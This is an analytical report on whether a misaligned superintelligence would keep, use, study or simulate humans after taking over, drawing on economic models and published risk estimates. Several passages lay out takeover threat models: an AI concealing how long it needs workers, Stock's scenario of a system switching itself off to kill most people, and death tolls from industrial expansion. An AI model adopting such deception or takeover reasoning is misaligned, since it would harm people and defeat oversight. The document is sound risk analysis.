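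*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the spread of task difficulty as the main difference between these futures. That difference disappears with a superintelligence, which by definition can do even the hardest human tasks. The model does allow for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges, and enough of them could hold wages up. But those jobs are reserved because human customers and citizens want people to do them.

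Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once machines can replace human work, that work is worth the value of the computing power it saves. If the chips needed to replace an hour of your work could produce $3 of something else, nobody will pay you more than $3 for the hour. The wage doesn't reach zero, because chips always have other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read this as a formal version of the idea that an AI would trade with humans even if we were like ants to it.

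Restrepo argues that the AI wouldn't leave essential work to people for long, even though Ricardo's countries specialised. The AI could keep expanding its part of the work but people couldn't expand theirs, so the human part would soon hold back growth and the AI would take it over. Any work it left to people would be work that growth didn't depend on, perhaps hospitality or live performance.

People's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for brains, eight billion of them would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of all computation.

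The same model includes a proof that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because people there would have to outbid the AI economy for them, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. A superintelligence in control would also have to let the zone exist.

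Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts with the scarce resources. He writes output as

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

where A is technology, L is labour (including AI labour), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow s-fold while land and technology stay fixed, wages are multiplied by s⁻ᶜ. Suppose that c is 0.1. A thousandfold expansion would then halve wages, and a millionfold expansion would leave a quarter.

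Better technology can outweigh this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he doesn't expect it to last. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is hard to believe in a finite universe. When wages fell below subsistence in the past, workers died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. AI workers could go on working for less than a human needs to survive, so nothing would stop the fall. Barnett's guess, which doesn't come from the equation, is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125.

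| Model or argument | Assumption that drives the result | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, mild case | Some tasks always remain too hard for machines | It keeps rising |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI cases | Machines eventually do every task | It falls to what a machine earns |
| Restrepo | Only labour and computing are scarce, and computing keeps growing | The total stays above its old level, but its share of income vanishes |
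| Barnett | Land or energy is fixed and innovation slows down | It may fall below subsistence |
| Smith | Something limits AI that doesn't limit people | It can keep rising |

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that comparative advantage can't save people who have to compete with AI for food and energy. Smith expects governments to step in before that happens, which is reasonable if governments are still in charge. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the underlying point about today's labour market. Comparative advantage implies that some human work will remain valuable, but it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

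Low wages don't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people could live very well on investments and other income after their wages collapsed. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the economics is sound as long as shares and savings remain valid. After a takeover, shares would have value only if the system chose to honour them. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, ends with the bleaker possibility that an economy could run perfectly well "for the machines".

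### Do people still improve the AI's work?

People still do most of the world's work, and researchers can measure what a person adds to an AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, though they usually did better than the person alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the stronger of the two and to make the result worse when the AI was.

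Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. In nearly all of them, the human made the final decision. A superintelligence would make the final decision itself and could ignore bad advice, so a human helper would at worst waste its time.

Doctors had the same difficulty with a stronger model. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors hard cases to diagnose. Those using GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but many of the doctors who had it didn't use its better answers.

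AI research is a harder test, and it matters most for how long people stay useful. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said its systems could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene. Anthropic announced the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings.

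An outside test was less favourable to AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. People seem to add most by deciding which questions are worth asking and recognising a bad answer. This evidence shows that people are useful now and that their role is shrinking fast at one company, but it doesn't show that they would be useful to a superintelligence, which would be better at those judgments too.

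Software already hires people in small ways. Amazon's Mechanical Turk has let programs post tasks for human workers since 2005. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands and other jobs that need a human body. Agents there pay largely for physical presence, such as someone to collect a parcel or look at a building, and the price depends on how scarce robots are.

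These services also show why human work is so cheap at the moment. An agent that pays someone $30 to collect a parcel hasn't paid for the worker's childhood, schooling or hospital care, because an economy that people run for themselves has already paid for them. The upkeep test begins to matter only when the system controls the resources that the human economy depends on.

### Caretakers, backups, bees and servants

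People who expect a superintelligence to keep us for our usefulness usually have a particular job in mind. The simplest is caretaker, the role Butler imagined. Today's computers depend on miners, chip factories and electricians, so a system that destroyed humanity before it had robots to replace them would also destroy itself. But building those robots would be one of its first priorities, and the human caretakers would be helping to build them.

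A better reason to keep people is insurance. If a solar storm or a flaw shared by all of the system's copies disabled every machine at once, humans might survive to restart it because they work differently from machines. Suppose the chance of such a failure is one in 10,000 each year, spare machines would fail to recover from it half the time, and people would then succeed one time in ten. Keeping people would save the system's whole future with a probability of about five in a million each year. Christiano estimated that the system would gain at most a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even this small chance of preventing a total loss could make keeping people worthwhile.

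But people who can restart a superintelligence might also be able to build a rival, as Soares warned. If they had more than a five in a million chance each year of doing comparable damage, they would no longer be worth keeping as insurance. The system could reduce that danger by keeping them obedient and ignorant, but this would make them less useful in an emergency that nobody had planned for. A more varied set of spare machines might be better insurance. Even if the argument works, it only supports keeping a small, skilled and closely watched population rather than all eight billion people.

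The comparison with bees works best for pollination, which is valuable and which we have no cheap way to replace. Bees also pollinate without instructions, as a result of feeding themselves. Apart from data about ourselves, it's hard to name anything people produce just by going about their lives that a superintelligence would want. If the system kept us only in case we turned out to be useful later, that possibility would have to be valuable enough to justify the resources used to keep us alive, and keeping a few thousand people would preserve most of that value.

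Greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with a partner or conquer it, but also easier to replace it. This weakens the argument some people make that, because ability helps with cooperation as well as conquest, there is no reason to expect a capable system to prefer conquest. Beekeepers have never been able to build a better bee, but a superintelligence might be able to build something that works better than a human.

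Stock claims that humans are already excellent servants. They spend enormous sums on power stations, chips and data centres, mine the rare minerals that go into them, and think it was all their own idea. This describes well how useful people are to AI development today, but we can infer little from it about how useful they will be after they finish, because their work is most valuable while the infrastructure is still being built.

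Stock describes how the system could drop us, though he doesn't expect it to happen. The system would wait for about a century while people put it in charge of transport, commerce and food, and trained robots to do everything they now do. Then it would switch itself off. Without power or supplies, 95% of people would die within months, and the system could restart and hunt down the rest. The people serving the system would have made themselves unnecessary by doing their jobs well. They would also be useless as a backup, since Stock imagines that they would have forgotten how to live without technology.

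### How long the usefulness lasts

Early in a takeover, human effort could be worth a great deal. Robots might still be scarce and chips limited, and people would be feeding themselves. The system would then have good reason to keep factories and mines running, and perhaps to pay the workers well. Optimists and pessimists can both be right, because optimists are often describing this period and pessimists the one after it.

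Restrepo describes two ways machines could replace human workers. If chips are the bottleneck, the replacement is gradual and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful and software is the bottleneck, the wage for a skill drops suddenly when the last task requiring it is automated. A system that became superintelligent through better software, on existing chips, would be closer to the second case. Robots and factories would still take time to build, so manual workers might be replaced later than office workers.

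The end state is much less favourable to people. By then the system could make its own machines, and it could use any land or energy that kept a person alive to run more of them. Human work might still have a price, but that price would have to cover the worker's upkeep, and it would do so in hardly any of the proposed exceptions. The most plausible exception is a small backup population, which would give the system no reason to keep anyone else.

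Being useful for a while doesn't guarantee people good treatment during that time. A system that needed electricians for ten years would need them healthy enough to work, but it could get them to work by paying them or by threatening them. It would also have a reason to hide how long it needed them, since electricians who knew they were training their replacements might stop.

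## Checking whether it would study living people

Researchers keep laboratory animals to learn from them, whether or not the animals can do useful work. A superintelligence that had replaced every human worker might still keep people for the same reason, but only if it wanted knowledge about humans and living humans were the best source of it.

### Reasons to study us

The most practical reason to study living people is to predict resistance. While people still control armies and power stations, a misaligned system would benefit from predicting how they would respond to a threat, a bribe or a lie. This would give it a strong interest in human psychology before and during a takeover, but much less afterwards, once nobody could stop it.

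A system that planned to spread through space might also study humans to prepare for meeting aliens or machines that aliens had built, which could be the most dangerous things it ever encountered. Humanity is the only known example of evolution producing a species that builds machines. People who make this argument on internet forums correctly point out that it applies even to a system that cares only about making gold atoms. But because humanity is a single example, the system could learn everything about eight billion humans and still know little about how evolved minds differ from one another. It might learn more by breeding crows for intelligence or by simulating evolution from many starting points.

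A superintelligence might also study living people to reconstruct its own origins, since machines built elsewhere may have had similar ones. Humans designed the system and wrote much of what it learned from. But most of that is already on record, and mainly those who worked on the system or lived through its arrival could add to it. Unless it extended their lives, they would all be dead within about a century, and their great-grandchildren would have nothing to add.

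In all these cases, the system wants knowledge as a means to something else. It could also want knowledge for its own sake. To illustrate the difference, *maximal curiousity is not useful* describes a child who loves dinosaurs and isn't learning about them to achieve anything. This kind of curiosity could outlast any threat from humans or aliens, so it could sustain research on people for much longer.

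### A plan to make AI curious

Elon Musk has proposed deliberately building this kind of curiosity into an AI. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said the best safety plan he could come up with was to make an AI "maximally curious". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

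The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that when researchers take an interest in fruit flies, it "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, but after seeing what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

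He expects that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, and run mostly crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, so hardly anyone would spend time in a laboratory. Then it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. A superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated by them. If it did have something like fascination, it could use our matter and energy to build minds it found more interesting than ours. Musk's comparison with Mars doesn't address this, because a populated Earth would also have to be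 more interesting than anything else the system could make out of the planet.

Their claim depends on how many of a system's possible goals would make humans the most interesting subject, and nobody knows how to count those goals. A system trained on human writing might well pick up human ideas about what is interesting, including a strong interest in other people. That makes research on humans more likely than it would be if the system's goals were random. Human curiosity in a system isn't reassuring, though, because it also leads people to experiment on mice.

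According to both replies, nobody could reliably build such an AI anyway. Alexander argues that developers can reward a system for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A system that wanted to know the position of every atom might explore at first and later prefer an empty solar system, which is easier to know completely. One curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children.

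*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that after xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that xAI couldn't reliably control Grok with a written instruction, but it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would find interesting.

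### Does it only have to be slightly worthwhile?

Some people on the same forums argue that the system would experiment on people even if the experiments were only slightly worthwhile, because keeping people alive, or keeping copies of them, would take very little of its resources.

The argument is right that the threshold would be low as a percentage. Suppose a research population takes a billionth of the system's resources, in line with Christiano's upper estimate for sparing everyone. If the system wanted paperclips and expected to make 10³⁰ of them, it could use that billionth to make 10²¹, so the research would have to be worth more than 10²¹ paperclips. One useful discovery about hostile aliens might be worth that much, but the system would keep people for it only if it couldn't make the same discovery with fewer resources.

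The argument works better for a system whose goals are easy to satisfy. If its only goal were to protect one paperclip, it would have almost all its resources left for research that might reveal a threat.

Extinction is also permanent, so a system that wasn't sure whether it would ever need humans might hesitate to destroy the only ones. But it could keep most of what it might need as frozen tissue, genomes and brain scans, which don't have to be fed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving our brains "in amber" or recording the arrangement of our atoms in a file. If it would keep us because doing so takes few resources, it has a stronger reason to keep an archive than a town of living people.

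### What a result is worth

A system that wants knowledge as a means to other goals benefits from a result only if that result could change a decision. The value of information is how much better the system expects to do if it decides after seeing the result than if it decides now.

In an invented example, each person lives near one machine they could sabotage. The system loses 1 unit by guarding a machine and 10 if the machine is sabotaged, so guards are worthwhile if more than 10% of people would commit sabotage. The system assigns equal probability to the true share being 5% or 30%.

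| Share who would commit sabotage | Cost per machine with guards | Cost per machine without guards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1.75 |

Without a study, the system would guard every machine, at a loss of 1 unit each. If it learned the share first, it would post guards only in the 30% case, and its average loss would fall to 0.75 units per machine. The study is therefore worth up to 0.25 units per machine, or 250 million units for a billion machines.

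Now suppose the system gets better at repairs, so that it loses only half a unit when a machine is sabotaged. It would never post guards, even if everyone were a saboteur, so the study would be worth nothing. As the system became more secure, studies of many other questions about human behaviour would lose their value in the same way.

### How many people it would need

Even a valuable study might not need many subjects. If a share p of people have some trait, and the system estimates p by studying n people independently, the typical error is

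√(p(1 − p) / n)

The error is largest when p is 50%. With 10,000 subjects it is then 0.5 percentage points, and with 8 billion it is about 0.0006. Using 800,000 times as many people makes the estimate only about 900 times more precise. (If the system studied everyone alive, it would know the exact share among them, and the remaining error would apply only to other people like them.)

For the sabotage decision, 100 people would nearly always be enough to tell 5% from 30%. The decision changes at 10%, so precision would matter more if the true share were close to that, but 90,000 people would be enough to measure it to a tenth of a percentage point. A scenario in which all of humanity is kept in laboratories therefore needs a reason for studying the other eight billion people.

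The formula is too pessimistic about large numbers in some cases. It assumes the system is measuring one common trait in people who don't affect each other.

- **Rare traits.** If one person in ten million has a trait, a sample of 10,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including anyone with it. The world has about 800 such people.
- **Interactions.** Two unrelated traits that each occur in one person in a thousand occur together in one in a million. About 8,000 people alive would have both, but a sample of 10,000 would probably include none of them.
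- **Whole societies.** People in the same town share prices, rumours and leaders, so for a question about towns, 10,000 residents of one town count as a single observation. Comparing 10,000 separate towns of that size would take 100 million people.
- **Long time spans.** Finding out how a childhood famine affects someone's grandchildren takes most of a century, however many people take part.

The system might be able to study rare traits and interactions without keeping a large population. It could screen everyone once and keep only the unusual people, or edit the relevant genes into a few embryos. Studying societies with only a few people would be harder, so if a superintelligence did keep millions of people for research, it would more likely watch them live together than keep them in separate cages.

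Critics of the forum argument say that one generation would supply more than enough data. A defender replied that humans are such an important clue about aliens that studying them could stay worthwhile for billions of years. But even if there were always more to learn, further study would have to be worth more than anything else the system could do with the same resources, and it would probably learn the most useful things early. One generation does seem too short for questions about inheritance or social change. Several centuries of research are plausible, but billions of years would need a much better argument.

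A system that wanted knowledge for its own sake could have reason to study humans even if the results wouldn't change any of its decisions. But it would still have to choose between its ten-thousandth study of humans and its first study of something else.

### AI systems that already study people

Much weaker systems have already run experiments on people. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Virtuous Machines*, describes a group of AI agents that carried out three psychology studies. The agents proposed hypotheses about visual memory and mental imagery, planned the methods, wrote the analysis code and drafted the papers. They collected data from 288 people online for the first study and used the same data for the other two. All three studies found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared.

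People still set the limits. The researchers told the agents which tests they could use, partly because of what the ethics committee had approved. The agents could have launched the experiment themselves, but the researchers checked it and launched it by hand. Two of the researchers monitored messages from participants.

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) let agents launch the experiments too. The researchers chose the question, which was what sequences of coin flips look random to people. The agents then invented theories, recruited participants, collected their answers and revised the theories. They ran nine experiments with 40 participants each, and data collection took no more than 48 minutes per experiment. The agents' best theory explained 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained, though it only modestly revised existing ideas.

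The agents chose coin sequences by expected information gain, which measures how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Unlike the value of information, it doesn't depend on whether anyone will use the answer. A system that tried to maximise it everywhere would be close to Musk's curious AI.

AI agents with less supporting software did much worse. The AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and a shared group chat, asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to design and run a study of people. The agents decided to test how an AI's personality affects trust. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they collected only 39 of the 126 responses they needed. AI Digest's *Research Robots* adds that they forgot to include the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare.

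The clearest violation of consent came from human researchers. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts pretended to be a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The team's instructions to that model falsely claimed that the users had consented, presumably because the model might otherwise have refused.

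Forum members learned of the experiment only after it ended. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. After complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

| Study | Who chose the question | Who consented |
|---|---|---|
| Wehr and colleagues | AI agents, using tests that people had selected | The participants, who saw an information and consent page |
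| Prystawski and colleagues | The researchers, while agents chose the theories and coin sequences | The participants, through a form the researchers supplied |
| AI Village | The organisers asked for a human study, and the agents chose its topic | People who chose to answer the survey |
| University of Zurich | The researchers | None of the forum users |

These systems show that an AI can already do much of the work of studying people once someone gives it the task, though none of them started such research on its own. The Zurich experiment also shows that this research needs neither a laboratory nor force, because the subjects were arguing on a website they already used. A superintelligence could learn a lot this way before anyone knew it was conducting research.

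### Replacing the living subjects

In the study by Wehr and colleagues, running the AI cost about $114 per project, while paying the participants cost about $4,500. Anyone facing those prices has a reason to look for substitutes for human participants.

Governments are already trying to replace laboratory animals, the first of Russell and Burch's three principles. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. The agency wants companies to use computer models and human cells instead. The British government's strategy of November 2025 aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030. Neither plan would end animal research. Replacement is easiest for routine tests with known right answers, because researchers can check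 the new method against the old one, and harder for experiments whose results nobody can predict.

Models of human behaviour are at a similar stage. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one that would work for any psychology experiment that can be written out as text. They created the model, Centaur, by further training Meta's language model Llama on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

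The team tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. Their published scores imply that Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices better than the other models when the researchers changed a game's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that had two. On logic problems, which the team had kept out of its training, the probability was only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

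Critics doubt how much this reveals about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared Centaur with people on only three of its tasks, because Centaur accepts only text.

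Even a superintelligence that only wanted to predict what people would do might need to know why they do it, because a model that matches behaviour for the wrong reasons may fail when conditions change. Centaur was trained on people's behaviour in psychology experiments, and nobody has tested whether it could predict people living under a machine's control.

### Copying particular people

Other researchers try to simulate specific individuals. In 2024 a Stanford team interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer surveys as each person would. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported that the model was 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers two weeks later. People often answer differently the second time, so the model got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

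Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since updated the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They compared several ways of predicting how 1,052 people answered a long-running US social survey.

| Method | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
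| AI given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| AI also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, race and politics were hardly better than assuming they would give the usual answer. The interview made predictions of opinions much better, but not predictions of behaviour in games played for real money, where the simulated people remained too rational. That failure would matter for a system that needed to predict what people would do under pressure.

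A harder test gave worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their "digital twins". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Simulations given only demographic details scored 0.746, those given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20.

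The twins were also poor substitutes for a sample of the population. Their average answer was about as far from the true human average as the average of ten people's answers would typically be. Simulating more people this way wouldn't fix the problem, because the errors don't cancel out. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) warns that errors in individual twins carry over when the twins are combined into groups. For these questions, a survey of 10,000 living people would be far more accurate than any number of such twins.

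Simulating a population directly can work better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new kinds of questions, however, it predicted the distribution of answers less accurately than large commercial models did.

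Researchers are also starting to simulate societies, which are especially hard to study with a small sample of people. Shirani and Bayati at Stanford GSB built a social network of 20,000 AI agents and showed them messages based on those in a Facebook experiment during the 2010 election. They can rerun the simulation as often as they like, which they couldn't do with the real election.

We can't infer much from these weaknesses about how good a superintelligence's models would be, because today's simulations mostly rely on what people write or tell an interviewer, whereas a superintelligence might have brain scans and recordings of whole lives. It would still have difficulty knowing whether a model was right about a situation no human had been in. To find out, it might have to put some living people in that situation and compare their responses with the model's predictions. So it would probably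 still need some living subjects after it no longer needed large numbers of them. It might keep a few thousand to check its models against, and stop once the checks no longer turned up surprises.

### When the model might suffer

Replacing living subjects with simulations might not end the suffering. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious. He imagines an AI creating trillions of these minds to study human psychology, exposing them to various stimuli, and destroying them once they yield no more information. He compares them to laboratory rats.

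Nobody knows how detailed a simulation of a person must be to have experiences. Centaur predicts which option a gambler will choose, and there is little reason to think it feels anything when the gambler loses. A copy that reproduced everything a person's brain does would be a much stronger candidate for consciousness, although some philosophers deny that any computer program could have experiences. For most purposes the system could use something closer to Centaur. Alexander expects it to prefer simulations that need little computing power where they are good enough, like the residents of the computer game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

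Detailed copies would be most useful where simple models fail, which might often be in extreme situations where the system had little data. Unfortunately, a conscious copy may also suffer most in those situations.

A full copy would also be a better experimental subject than the original. The system could start a thousand identical copies of a woman on the same morning, change one thing for half of them, and know that any lasting difference between the two groups came from that change. It could then restart them with no memory of the experiment. Researchers can't do this with living people, who differ from each other and remember what happens to them. So a system that wanted to understand individuals in detail might have a reason to make copies even if it already had plenty of humans.

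There could also be far more copies than living people. A system that used one part in 10²⁰ of its computing power on detailed copies could run 10¹⁶ minds at once, more than a million for every person alive today, based on Restrepo's figure for future computers and the higher figure he cites for brains. The figure for computers is extremely speculative, and the system might want no copies at all. But a small share of a superintelligence's computing power could still be enough to run more minds than have ever lived.

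Yudkowsky and Soares include copies of people in the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living. A superintelligence kills everyone but keeps records of them, and its probes eventually meet aliens who have a superintelligence of their own. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run the people in it for their own purposes, in something like a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard this as a happy ending.

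## Judging the mild case: comfortable keeping that ends in killing

A superintelligence that wanted to study living people would have to give something up to keep them, whether it kept a few thousand to check its models against or all eight billion. If it had to give up a lot, it would be unlikely to keep us in comfort, however interesting we were. Most people who have tried to estimate the sacrifice think it would be tiny, but they disagree about whether that would save anyone.

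### The price of a habitable Earth

Suppose the system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap so that light could still reach Earth. The share of the Sun's output it would give up is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Here r is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The result is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figure on which Yudkowsky bases his comparison with the French billionaire.

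People could live on much less than that. Growing food for eight billion people, at ten kilowatts of sunlight each, would take about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. The average American also uses nearly ten kilowatts of energy for everything from heating to factories. Supplying that much to everyone from solar panels would bring the total to roughly one part in a trillion, so keeping people comfortable would be nearly as easy as keeping them alive.

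Sunlight may not be the main thing a system would give up by sparing people, though. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that a system expanding its industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect. He finds this more plausible than people dying because solar collectors block the sunlight. To keep the planet habitable, the system would have to delay its expansion by "more like a month than a year". He thinks so short a delay would lose it very little, so he puts the gain from killing everyone at only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources.

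A rough calculation supports him. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume within reach therefore falls by about three parts in 16 billion a year, or one in five billion. A month's delay would lose roughly one part in 60 billion.

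Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the system's resources. Keeping people in shelters would take less still, and keeping only running copies of their minds might take a trillionth. A system with a faint wish to keep humans alive might therefore boil the oceans and put us in a shelter, and our comfort would depend entirely on that shelter.

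### Affordable things that nobody buys

Soares doesn't dispute that sparing us would take few resources. He argues that a system indifferent to people would gain nothing by sparing them, so even a tiny loss would be too much. Besides using the Sun, it could extract energy from Earth's living things, as long as this yielded more energy than it used.

Yudkowsky adds that a great many things are affordable. A man with $170 billion who gave away $77 at a time, at random, would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts. He could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion things, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

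The fractions also look less negligible as absolute amounts. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, by one common estimate, a year's delay loses about four of them, and a month's delay loses a third of a galaxy, with tens of billions of stars. People might describe two systems as caring about us slightly even though only one would accept such a loss. A system that set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor wishes could easily spare that much, but one that preferred an extra galaxy to a living humanity would refuse to delay, however many galaxies it already had.

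Guarding people would take resources too. Soares thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival AI. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use far less than a trillionth of the system's resources. That seems right for a system that has already won control, so security is a weak reason for it to kill everyone, but a system still fighting for control might have no guards to spare.

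### Who would be left to keep

A superintelligence can keep only the people who survive its rise to power. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at 50%, mostly because AI systems might fight each other or be too weak to contain people without killing them. In a war, a few days' delay to spare people could decide which AI won, even if it hardly mattered to the AIs as a group. A weaker system might also carry out threats to make people back down. He adds that a system might want something specific, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre, or be unwilling to wait. He thinks each of these is a more likely cause of death than a system that simply doesn't care about people.

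Greenblatt also assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over. He expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. He attributes the danger to three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth unliveable | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Killing helps the AIs to gain power or keep it | 5%, if growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
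| The AIs want to kill people, or alter them so much that it amounts to killing | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

After combining the causes, he estimates that about 35% of people would die in the cases without extinction. The average share of people who die across all cases is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

The figures for industrial growth depend mostly on a guess about whether the AIs would have any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small one, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He thinks a small motive would be enough about 85% of the time, so it would save most people in roughly 70% of takeovers. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. With that estimate, most people would be saved in only about 10% of takeovers.

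In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average. He thinks a takeover would probably either kill relatively few people or cause extinction, because humans would fight back. For industrial growth to kill billions of people who weren't resisting, the AIs would first have to disarm everyone almost instantly, and care just enough to do so without bloodshed but not enough to mind killing them afterwards.

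These estimates are guesses, and people revise them a lot. A commenter on Soares's post who appears to be Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third and later to about 20%. Greenblatt's 75% chance that humanity avoids extinction also includes outcomes other than comfortable keeping. Some survivors might live freely, others might live in shelters, and he notes that some might suffer outcomes as bad as death that he doesn't count as death.

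### What hens suggest about comfort

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system would keep people in comfort even if it needed them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry and an optimist who points out that human bodies are symmetrical. They reply that the AI could probably make something more symmetrical out of the same atoms. If it had to use humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one, or engineer better ones, and store them as compactly as possible.

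They compare this to egg farming. Nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs than keeping hens, but that hasn't made hens' lives pleasant. Companies that wanted more eggs crowded the hens together because that was the cheapest way to get them. McMahan's *Eating meat* describes factory-farmed animals as suffering more or less continuously until slaughter.

Farmers also changed the animals. Canadian researchers reported in 2014 that, at eight weeks, a 2005 breed of chicken was more than four times as heavy as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some modern chickens have breasts so large that they can't walk. Even farmers who treat their cattle more personally decide which ones will mate. A superintelligence might likewise keep humans but have no use for the people alive today.

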